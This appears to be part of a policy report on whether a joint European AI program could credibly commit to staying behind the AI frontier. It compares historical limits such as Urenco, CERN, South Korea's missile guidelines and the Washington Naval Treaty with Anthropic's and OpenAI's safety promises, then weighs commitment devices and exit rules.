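The worst failure was the theft of centrifuge designs by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took copies home in 1975. Pakistan based its enrichment program on them and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of the three governments wanted this, but they had promised to "ensure" that it did not happen. Their inspectors measured uranium in the plants, so they had little chance of noticing someone copying drawings.

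The partners also quarrelled over customers. In 1978 many Dutch politicians wanted stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied enriched uranium to Brazil, while the British and German governments wanted to go ahead. The Dutch eventually agreed to the sale, and the partnership survived.

Any partner has been free to leave with a year's notice since July 1981, but the Dutch treaty database's entry, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, shows no withdrawal. A partner that left would still be bound by the weapons promises and safeguards until the governments agreed on a replacement. A later treaty signed in Cardiff, which the UK Government has published, expanded the arrangement by letting the French company Areva use Urenco's centrifuges for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Urenco (2017) still described itself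 as bound by the Almelo terms and open to both sets of inspectors.

This record is impressive, but the Almelo treaty never required the partners to stay behind their competitors. It requires them to combine their research so as to "achieve and maintain a competitive position". They could build the best centrifuges in the world and sell to power stations everywhere without breaking any of their promises.

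The same is true of CERN, even though its 1953 convention bans military work and requires it to publish. CERN has no inspectorate to enforce the ban. It relies on publication and on thousands of visiting scientists, who would probably notice a secret weapons project.

It is less clear who wanted the ban. Seifert, in an informal history of the laboratory's founding, suggests that American officials liked the idea of a European laboratory without test reactors because it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe while producing science that the United States could use. Seifert admits that much of the account is inference. The physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who did much of the work of setting up CERN, had his own reasons for wanting a ban. According to Seifert, Amaldi gave up fission research in 1942 to stay out of the war effort and later refused a post in Chicago because of the secrecy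 there.

If American officials did hope to slow European weapons programs, the convention was a weak tool, because it applied only to the laboratory, not to its members. Britain had tested a bomb before signing, and France tested one in 1960 while it was a member.

The publication rule has come under more strain than the military one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the big CERN experiments held back some papers from journals for months because their members could not agree on how to list Russian institutes, though they still put the results online. Otherwise, scientists have kept both rules for seventy years with little trouble. Particle physicists want to publish, and armies have found little use for the particles they discover. The leading AI developers, by contrast, do not want to publish their work, and armies have found uses for it.

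### Limits from a stronger ally

In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. After it failed again in November 1971, the two countries had to rely on the United States for the launches.

The US government agreed to launch the satellites only for experimental use. France and Germany could not use them for a commercial service that might compete with Intelsat, the international satellite network in which an American company held the largest share. "Experimental" is vague, but the condition was easy to check because a commercial service would need paying customers. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. France and Germany ran them as an experimental system until the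 mid-1980s, so in a narrow sense the limit held.

People often tell this story as the origin of Ariane, the European rocket that first flew in December 1979 and within about a decade was launching roughly half of the world's commercial satellites. In this version, the Americans created their strongest competitor by trying to protect a monopoly.

The dates only partly support the claim that American conditions led Europe to build Ariane. European ministers approved the rocket in July 1973, after talks with Washington had begun but well before the first Symphonie launch. France had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1965 and already wanted a larger one. It also paid more than 60% of Ariane's development costs, while West Germany was more interested in building a laboratory for the American space shuttle. The American conditions probably gave France a better argument with its partners,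 but France would have pressed for a rocket anyway. For governments that resent a supplier's terms to build an alternative, one of them has to want it enough to pay most of the cost.

South Korea's missile limits lasted much longer. In 1978 the country tested its first ballistic missile, which its engineers had developed from an American air-defence missile. The US government worried about an arms race on the peninsula and about South Korea putting nuclear warheads on long-range missiles, since the country had only recently abandoned a secret nuclear weapons program. South Korea agreed in a 1979 exchange of letters not to build ballistic missiles with a range above 180 kilometres or a warhead heavier than 500 kilograms. In return it got American missile technology and parts.

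This was a straightforward capability ceiling. North Korea was not bound by it and kept improving its missiles, so the two governments kept raising the ceiling.

| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with a 500 kg warhead | South Korea had tested its first ballistic missile |
| 2001 | 300 km with a 500 kg warhead | North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 |
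| 2012 | 800 km with a 500 kg warhead, or heavier warheads at shorter ranges | North Korea had tested nuclear weapons twice and attempted more long-range launches |
| 2017 | 800 km with any warhead | North Korea had carried out its sixth nuclear test |
| 2021 | None | The US and South Korean presidents ended the guidelines at a summit |

Limits in kilometres and kilograms are harder to check than they look, because a flight test shows only how far a missile flew, not how far it could have flown with more fuel or a lighter warhead. No international body inspected South Korea's program. The United States relied on information from Seoul, its control over parts, and its own observation of tests.

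Removing the limit on warhead weight also weakened the limit on range. South Korea could then build a missile powerful enough to carry two tonnes for 800 kilometres, and such a missile would fly much farther with a light warhead. In their last four years, the guidelines therefore allowed South Korea to get most of the way to a longer-range missile without breaking any rule. This shortened its breakout time, in the same sense as for a joint AI program.

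South Korea also developed cruise missiles that could reach well over 1,000 kilometres, which the 2001 guidelines permitted because they set no range limit for cruise missiles with warheads of up to 500 kilograms.

The guidelines lasted 42 years in some form, a remarkably long time for a limit that a richer ally had pressed on a country with a nuclear-armed neighbour. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and could not easily defy it, and the two governments raised the limit whenever the gap became too awkward. A limit that members raise whenever it becomes a burden may restrain them for a while, but outsiders would be unwise to rely on the original figure.

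### Japan's smaller fleet

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to a follower-only mandate. Britain, the United States and Japan had begun an expensive race to build battleships, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty, which France and Italy also signed, allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. It also limited the size of individual ships and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

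Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. Its naval planners thought a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, so on paper Japan could defend itself. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was large enough to attack.

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 60% if the Americans held firm. They did, and Japan accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. Japan also kept *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap.

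The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments had to tell one another when they began and finished a replacement ship and how large it was. That worked fairly well for battleships, because nobody can build one quickly or secretly. It worked less well for cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The navies began to compete in cruisers instead, and Japan and Italy both built some well over the 10,000-ton limit.

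A 1930 treaty limited the number of cruisers too. It allowed Japan close to 70% of the American tonnage across the smaller classes of ship, but only 60% for the largest cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers saw this as a second humiliation. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had forced the treaty through over their objections, died in 1931 after an ultranationalist shot him.

The ratio had been easier for Japan to accept because for years the American Congress did not pay for all the ships that the treaties allowed. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to full treaty strength, which meant that Japan's fleet would become weaker relative to America's. In December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

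Less than a year later, Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Its designers had started work while the treaty was still in force. Even so, Japan needed four years to finish the ship, and the two years' notice had given its rivals time to start building too.

The Depression, the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and the collapse of civilian control over policy would have endangered any agreement, so the ratio was not solely to blame. But it gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a simple and popular complaint, that the treaty made Japan permanently inferior. A follower-only mandate would give opponents in Paris or Tokyo the same complaint. Theirs would be stronger in one respect, because the leaders in 1922 also limited their own fleets, whereas the mandate would limit only the joint program.

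### Anthropic and the frontier

AI companies have made promises much closer in subject to the one a joint program would make, but there has been much less time to test them. Anthropic is the most useful case because it began with the dilemma a safety-minded follower would face.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) shares the *CERN for AI* plan's premise that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, but it also warns against research that speeds up the arrival of dangerous technology. The company therefore generally did not publish work that made AI more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

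In these statements, Anthropic described what it had done and what it preferred, but it did not promise to stay behind anyone. It also warned in the same text that too much caution would leave safety researchers working far behind the frontier.

Some early investors and outside observers report a stronger promise. They say they left private conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier. One understood that it would build frontier models for research but release only ones that a competitor had already matched. Some employees have replied that this was a strategic preference at the time and never a commitment, and one says it was clear to them before they joined that the company would advance the state of the art. These are recollections of private talks, so they don't establish what Amodei said. If there was such a promise, nobody outside the company could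 have measured whether Anthropic was keeping it.

Whatever the understanding was, it did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests, and the company is now one of the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company has more power to draw its competitors into better safety practices. Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. The argument for leading may be right, but almost any safety-minded developer could use it to justify moving to the front.

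In September 2023, Anthropic made a different kind of promise in writing, a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied the safeguards it required to its models' abilities. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. The original text, as PC Gamer quotes it, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities advanced faster than the safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. The policy therefore set a capability ceiling that the company could raise by improving its safeguards.

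Anthropic tested its own models and decided whether they had reached a threshold. A year later it reviewed its compliance and reported several lapses, which it still lists on its website. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field had not designed its tests to show the required sixfold safety margin. It judged that these lapses had created little risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. The lapses were small, and few companies would have published them. But Anthropic could rewrite the rules it had failed to meet, which no treaty partner can do alone.

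Anthropic kept revising its safety policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections, it dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

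In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy completely and ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that better models had arrived before they finished.
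- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so Anthropic could not expect them to impose similar rules on everyone.
- The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise because it expected this pressure, before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up. That is more honest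 than waiting to break the promise, but it also means the promise lasted only while it was easy to keep.

The July version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, when it would lose the most by pausing. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

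Some changes made the policy stronger. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, must get outside reviews of some of them, and has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request more. Anthropic also credits the original policy with forcing it to build better safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The policy still serves as a way to disclose risk, but not as a limit that rivals could rely on. By July 2026 it had gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

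### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI adopted its charter in 2018, when it was a non-profit with no product comparable to ChatGPT. In the charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about a race to artificial general intelligence that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building such a system before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

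This promise to yield under certain conditions goes further than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it is nearly impossible to enforce. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is likely enough to succeed. The charter gives only an example of a trigger and leaves the details to separate agreements with each project. Its next principle is that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. OpenAI's staff could therefore work as hard as possible to win without breaking the promise, as long as they never concluded that a rival had met the conditions.

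Antitrust law might also have got in the way. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how American antitrust law could treat agreements between AI companies to limit output or divide a market. Even a small risk of prosecution may discourage companies from cooperating on safety, and a company that stopped competing to help its rival would run that risk.

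OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In April 2026 it published new principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat the promise to stop competing. He also promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when and why its principles change, without mentioning the old clause. Euronews (2026) noticed a broader shift away from artificial general intelligence as the organising idea.

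OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise either, since the charter was still on its website in June. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would apply to everyone, whereas the 2018 clause applied only to OpenAI.

### Comparing the promises

| Promise | Chosen or imposed | Measurable or vague | Technology | Received in return | What happened |
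|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's peaceful-use terms | Chosen | Mostly measurable | Slow | Shared technology and a profitable industry | In force since 1971 |
| CERN's ban on military work | Chosen | Fairly clear | Slow | Access to a world-leading laboratory | In force since 1954 |
| Symphonie's launch terms | Imposed | Vague, but easy to check | Moderate | Two launches | Kept until the satellites retired |
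| South Korea's missile guidelines | Accepted under pressure | Measurable | Slow | American technology and parts | Loosened from 2001, ended in 2021 |
| Japan's naval ratio | Negotiated | Measurable | Slow | Limits on rival fleets and Pacific bases | Ended in 1936 after notice |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Chosen | Partly measurable | Very fast | Reputation | Replaced after two and a half years |
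| OpenAI's promise to stop competing | Chosen | Vague | Very fast | Reputation | Never used, absent from the 2026 principles |

Whether a party chose its limit explains little about whether the limit lasted. Anthropic made its promise to pause voluntarily and was therefore free to drop it. South Korea accepted its guidelines under pressure and kept some version of them for four decades because it could not risk losing the ally that had asked for them.

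Making a promise measurable seems to affect how it ends more than whether it ends. Everyone knew when Japan left the naval treaty and when South Korea's range limit rose to 800 kilometres. But Anthropic's thresholds became uncertain before it changed them, and OpenAI's clause could stay on a website indefinitely without anyone being able to show that OpenAI had broken it. An open withdrawal gives rivals a chance to prepare, which they don't get when a promise gradually loses its meaning.

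The speed of AI progress probably matters a great deal. South Korea's missile range limit rose about 4.4-fold between 1979 and 2012, and diplomats needed years for each revision of the guidelines. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon of the best AI models grows 4.4-fold in less than eight months. The two measures are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests how often the members of a joint AI program might have to decide whether to renew a fixed ceiling.

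For a promise to last, the benefits each party receives also have to keep their value. Urenco's partners earn money from the joint companies as long as they cooperate. The non-proliferation treaty similarly offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. By contrast, South Korea needed American help less as its own industry improved. Anthropic and OpenAI won some trust from staff and the public, but no rival gave up anything in exchange, so neither company had a rival's concession to lose when it weakened its promise.

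A pattern outside these four points is the most discouraging for a follower-only program. The two promises that have clearly lasted never required anyone to be worse than a competitor. Japan and South Korea had to accept less military power than a rival was allowed or had already built, and both pushed for more as they became able to build it. A joint program that promised to stay behind the frontier would be in the same position as Japan and South Korea rather than Urenco.

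Seven hand-picked cases cannot prove that this is the reason. Urenco and CERN also had slow-moving technology, willing members and steady benefits, any of which could explain their survival. The famous cases may also be unusual, since historians write more about treaties that collapse than about limits that officials quietly keep. Even in a random sample of seven, two clear survivors would fit a true survival rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. And the two AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, so they hardly count as separate tests.

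Whether a promise lasted is also a separate question from whether it worked. Urenco's promise survived even though its centrifuge designs spread to Pakistan. The naval treaty failed in the end, but it held back battleship building for more than a decade. Even a limit that lasted only as long as Anthropic's promise to pause could cover the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, if it was in force in the right years.

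## Can member governments bind themselves against pressure to compete?

A joint program's limit matters most when its members most want to drop it. By then they will have paid for the chips and trained the staff, so lifting the limit will require little extra spending and the gain will look large. Even governments that sign the charter sincerely may therefore break it.

### The commitment problem

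Suppose that in 2027 the United States grants a joint program chip licences worth €10 billion to its members, who promise in return to stay twelve months behind the frontier. By 2030 the chips are running. Training a frontier model would cost another €2 billion, and the members expect it to bring them €6 billion. The only penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment, which they consider as bad as losing €1 billion. They would therefore be €3 billion better off by breaking it.

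The members could make their promise sincerely in 2027 and still break it later. American officials can work this out in 2027, and if they do, they will refuse the licences. The members then lose a deal worth €10 billion because they cannot stop themselves from taking €3 billion later. This is a commitment problem, in which a government would gain from making a promise only if it could stop itself from breaking it once that became profitable.

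The members could solve the problem in this example by raising the penalty above €4 billion or by making themselves unable to train the model. But the penalty needed would rise with the model's value. If losing access to American systems raised the value of a frontier model to €30 billion, the penalty would have to exceed €28 billion.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a more extreme case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country that promised restraint much richer or stronger. In the type shift problem, that country's aims may change, because new people take office or the same people change their minds.

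A joint program would have both problems. The European Future AI Initiative is due to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, and Emmanuel Macron, who helped launch it, must leave office that May.

### What von der Leyen and Snabe said

In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for the AI frontier to advance more slowly. Less than eleven weeks later, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), the EU's AI envoy set a deadline for catching up. Their actual words conflict much less than this apparently quick change in aims suggests.

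In the State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models, and that Europe should "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, also quote the line "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main frontier companies to discuss how Europe can support their pacing efforts, and further work with partners on evaluation and verification. Neither of these modest pledges limits what Europe itself may build.

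The envoy is Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens. He delivered a blueprint for industrial AI on 30 November, four months early. The blueprint, quoted in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), gives Europe about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction so that it can be among the leaders in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. He accepts that Europe is far behind in developing AI and thinks it can still gain a great deal by using it.

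Snabe took the same position in September. *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that he told commissioners to raise productivity rather than chase American and Chinese models. Both leaders want Europe to use AI well, and neither proposes racing to build the best model. The blueprint is also non-binding (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026).

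However, Snabe also recommends raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030, and setting up a European chip design house. If world capacity tripled by then, Europe's would have to grow about ninefold. Factories and hospitals might use all of it, but a government that later decided to race could use it too. A government can promote AI adoption while staying behind the frontier, but the equipment for adoption would shorten the breakout time and make a commitment to restraint harder to believe.

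Soares and Jahangir describe a major shift in von der Leyen's position, recalling that in 2025 she saw European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence". If one leader can change her position that much in a year and stay in office, a charter meant to last ten years cannot rely on anyone's present views.

### Who would want the limit lifted?

Another cutoff like the one in June 2026 would put the most sudden pressure on the members. Leicht suggests that one or two more might persuade countries that now prefer to deal with Washington to join a frontier project. The same events could persuade members of a follower program to turn it into a frontier project.

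Defence ministries would press more steadily, because they compare their systems with an adversary's. They also have money. In the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) says Europe has increased defence spending by almost 80% in five years. The Commission includes defence and space in its industrial AI plans, and *Pasiuntinys*, on the Lithuanian news site 15min, reports that Snabe wants faster adoption in defence. None of this is a demand for a frontier model, but a ministry that builds its network defences around the program's system will be among the first to complain when an attacker has a better one.

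National companies would want different things. A large user of AI such as Siemens might be content with a program that stayed behind the frontier, provided it could also buy American models. A developer such as Mistral might even welcome a limit on a public competitor, if the limit did not also apply to Mistral. Companies may well get some of what they want. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission appointed Snabe weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back the AI Act, and that critics thought this gave industry lobbyists too much influence.

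Exempting these companies would not reassure rivals either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, and they would probably see Mistral as an extension of French state power.

Governments will also want a fair industrial return. The European Space Agency has long awarded contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what that country pays in, and members of an AI program would probably ask for something similar. Leicht expects some treasuries to insist on local investment, and some countries to want secure data centres at home for national security work. A follower program has fewer contracts to award than a frontier program, so members who think their share is too small have a reason to ask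 for a bigger program. Local data centres also put some of the joint chips within physical reach of the governments that host them.

The program's director might be the next to ask for an exception, because the limit could make it hard to recruit. Leicht argues that the best researchers will not join anything that looks like a continuation of companies that failed to reach the frontier, and they will be even harder to recruit to a laboratory that has promised not to reach it. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, compounds. If so, a program that loses its best people will get worse at checking whether it is staying within its own limit. On the other hand, more than 1,200 people signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and a laboratory that needs 500 researchers could start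 by recruiting from that group.

Voters are harder to predict. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that the American and British public might support limits on AI development, but notes that there is little evidence from most other countries. Voters who favour limits on everyone could still object to funding a program that deliberately stays behind. Snabe's blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 2 from Europe, including Britain. A program that stays a year behind the frontier will do little to raise Europe's count, and opposition politicians will be able to cite that every year.

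### Which devices would hold?

Founders can try to make the limit harder to lift, penalize members for breaking it, or make it physically difficult to exceed. Each approach works against only some of these pressures.

If raising the program's limit requires unanimity, one government under pressure from a national company cannot raise it alone. Suppose each of seven governments has an 80% chance of wanting to lift the limit. If their decisions are independent, a simple majority would vote to lift it about 97% of the time, but all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. Adding voting members makes unanimous agreement even less likely. Leicht would deny full votes to outside funders of a frontier project so that it could decide quickly, but a program whose commitment must be credible has some reason to give them full votes.

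The calculation is too optimistic for a crisis, because a cutoff would change all seven members' minds at once. A frustrated majority could also offer the last hold-out a new data centre in exchange for its vote. But the rule would help the US government if it wanted to keep a follower's limit in place, because it would have to win over only one member. Leicht expects the US to tempt single members away from a frontier project with data centre investment and exemptions from export controls.

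To stop members from defecting, Leicht suggests that they commit most of the money, staff and access to infrastructure in advance, in a way that governments could not claw back. Members that sold out too early would also lose their stake. Leicht designed this for a program that races, and it would work badly if a program meant to stay behind the frontier copied it unchanged. If six of seven members decided to break the limit and the seventh left in protest, the seventh would forfeit its money and the other six would keep the laboratory.

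The penalty should therefore depend on who broke the limit. Members could leave deposits with a trustee in a country outside the program. The trustee would return the deposit of a member that left because of a breach and withhold the deposits of those responsible. In the 2030 example, deposits of €4 billion would raise the total penalty to €5 billion, enough to make the breach unprofitable. The same deposits would be far too small if a cutoff made a frontier model worth €30 billion. Money is also easier to tie up than researchers, who can resign, or chips, which a government can seize on its own territory.

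**A small fleet** of chips removes the ability to break out, so it should withstand pressure from a defence ministry even when a penalty would not. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a forbidden action extremely difficult or impossible. A program with only the European initiative's chips has something close to such a guarantee for now.

A shortage of computing power may not keep members behind the frontier for long. Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Renting an existing cluster would be faster. If Europe reached 15% of the world's computing power, members could also reassign chips from elsewhere.

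A small fleet of chips also leaves the program unable to serve its members in an emergency. Founders could reduce this problem by buying many chips and spreading them across sites with slow connections between them. These sites could run a finished model for hospitals and ministries, but with 2025 methods they would be poor at training a new one. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this limit on training, so auditors would need to check every year whether it still worked.

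A custodian in a non-member country could hold part of the key to the program's most capable models, so that no defence ministry could run them alone. Patell and Guest list this kind of escrow among their more speculative mechanisms. A program that has committed to staying behind the frontier could use it to lock away a model that turns out better than expected.

Relying on custody more broadly would be a mistake. If the charter let the program train frontier models as long as a custodian locked them up for a year, the breakout time would be almost zero, because members would only have to decide to use them. Custody also creates a new foreign dependence, which conflicts with the program's purpose of reducing foreign dependence. The models that hospitals use every day should stay under the members' control.

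Outside testers could publish the program's scores on fixed dates, without needing any government's approval. This would prevent members from quietly loosening the limit to please a company, and some researchers would value the openness when choosing where to work.

Publishing the scores is less useful as a punishment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. French or Polish voters are unlikely to turn against a government for giving them better AI. The scores might even add to the pressure to compete, because each release would show that the program was still behind. Snabe's careful sentence about industrial AI became a headline about overtaking the United States and China. Social media users ridiculed it, according to *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026), from the Chinese news site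 观察者网. Testers should at least publish what the system can do alongside how far behind it is.

Members have more reason to keep the limit if other countries provide something valuable only while it is in force. Finance ministers can then show voters what the country receives for staying behind the frontier. How strongly this deters a breach depends on how much of the benefit is still to come. In the first example, the members received licences worth €10 billion at the start and had nothing left to lose by 2030. Suppose the United States instead grants licences worth €2 billion each year from 2027 to 2031. At the start of 2030, members who already had enough chips to break out would still lose €4 billion in future licences, so breaking the limit would leave them €1 billion worse off. A year later, only €2 billion would remain, and they would gain €1 billion by breaking it.

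The deal therefore needs to have no fixed last payment, which is feasible because chips need replacing every few years. Access to American models would give members an even stronger reason to keep their promise because a supplier can cut it off at once, but that is also the drawback of relying on it.

If the United States itself cuts off supplies, this penalty disappears just as members have much more to gain from a frontier model. Members could fairly argue that they no longer owe Washington anything, but they would still have made a promise to everyone else. They could arrange to get some of the benefits from other countries, such as memory chips from South Korea if it stayed outside the program.

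None of these devices does much about recruitment. The program would have to attract researchers with work that companies do not offer, such as large experiments whose results they can publish in full.

### What changes for a weaker party?

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to make a credible promise if everyone were certain it was about to gain overwhelming power. Its rivals would fear that no penalty for breaking the promise could outweigh the gain, and that nobody would be strong enough to impose one.

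A joint program has an easier task in this respect. If it broke its limit, it would probably gain rough equality with American companies, which is valuable but short of domination. The United States could still withhold chips, and other countries could restrict trade. Such penalties might therefore deter Belgium or Canada, even though they would not deter a superpower with overwhelming AI.

The program can also make its promise at an earlier stage than the American one in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which concerns how a government would use a system it already had. A follower promises not to build such a system, and can make that promise believable by not buying the chips it would need. It can also use public pledges and internal rules, though these are about as weak for a coalition as for a single country. The paper's options concerning American war powers and secret military programs matter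 less for a civilian laboratory, unless its members let their armed forces take part.

Two of Patell and Guest's more hopeful points apply to both. Rivals are usually unsure what another country can do and what it intends, so a promise may change their behaviour even if it makes them only somewhat more confident. A promise also needs to last only until the strategic situation changes, so a twelve-month lag that held for five years could be well worth having.

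But a weaker party has less to gain from restraining itself. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive attack less likely. Nobody is likely to attack a European laboratory that is a year behind, so its member governments gain much less safety from holding back and will tire of it sooner.

### When should the limit end?

If the founders put the limit in a treaty without rules for exit, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. Finke sets out the relevant articles. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. One party alone usually cannot withdraw unless the founders meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party can appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances only under strict conditions, including that the parties did not foresee the change.

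Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. That makes sense for the treaty Finke has in mind, in which NATO states and China limit the computation used for training. It cannot be a reason to leave a joint follower program, because outsiders are already ahead when the program opens. After June 2026, members also could not easily claim that a cutoff was unforeseen. The founders should therefore write their own exit rules and not copy a clause that would let members leave immediately.

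Earlier treaties offer little help with wording the conditions for ending a commitment. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave early. Finke distinguishes conditions that loosen a limit from those that end it, and judges both by whether they track if the danger has passed, are easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and have worked before. Finke ranks tracking the danger first and sovereignty second.

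For a joint program, most events should at most loosen the limit.

| Event | Effect on a twelve-month lag | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff lasting a few weeks | None, since members can use stored models | Nobody |
| Lasting loss of both leading and open-weight models | A shorter lag until access returns | An independent panel |
| A rival's breakthrough | None at first; the limit rises twelve months later | The outside testers |
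| A verified pause by the leaders | The limit stops rising | The outside testers |
| Agreement that frontier AI is safe to build | The limit ends | All members, on expert advice |
| A new government or a smaller budget | None | Nobody |

Member governments should not declare an emergency themselves, because they would gain from declaring one. Finke considers a council of experts but warns that states may resist giving it power over a question as broad as the chance of a catastrophe. The council could instead judge narrower problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The emergency panel for a joint program would have even easier questions to answer, such as whether ministries in most member states had lost access and how far the best available open model was behind the frontier.

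Members might still try to create an emergency themselves, for example by rejecting an American company's reasonable terms and then reporting that they had no access. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to get a condition met, whatever its drafters intended. The charter should therefore not count a loss of access as an emergency if members caused it. An emergency should also shorten the lag by a fixed amount rather than end it, so that rivals know in advance how short it could become.

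A fixed end date is simple but gives members a reason to stockpile chips in the final year. The default when members disagree also matters. If the limit expired unless all seven members renewed it, and each independently had an 80% chance of wanting it gone, it would have about a 1 in 78,000 chance of surviving. Under the opposite default, it would continue unless all seven voted to end it. Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe. A joint program could use its first five years this way and keep the limit in force until the members agreed on a replacement.

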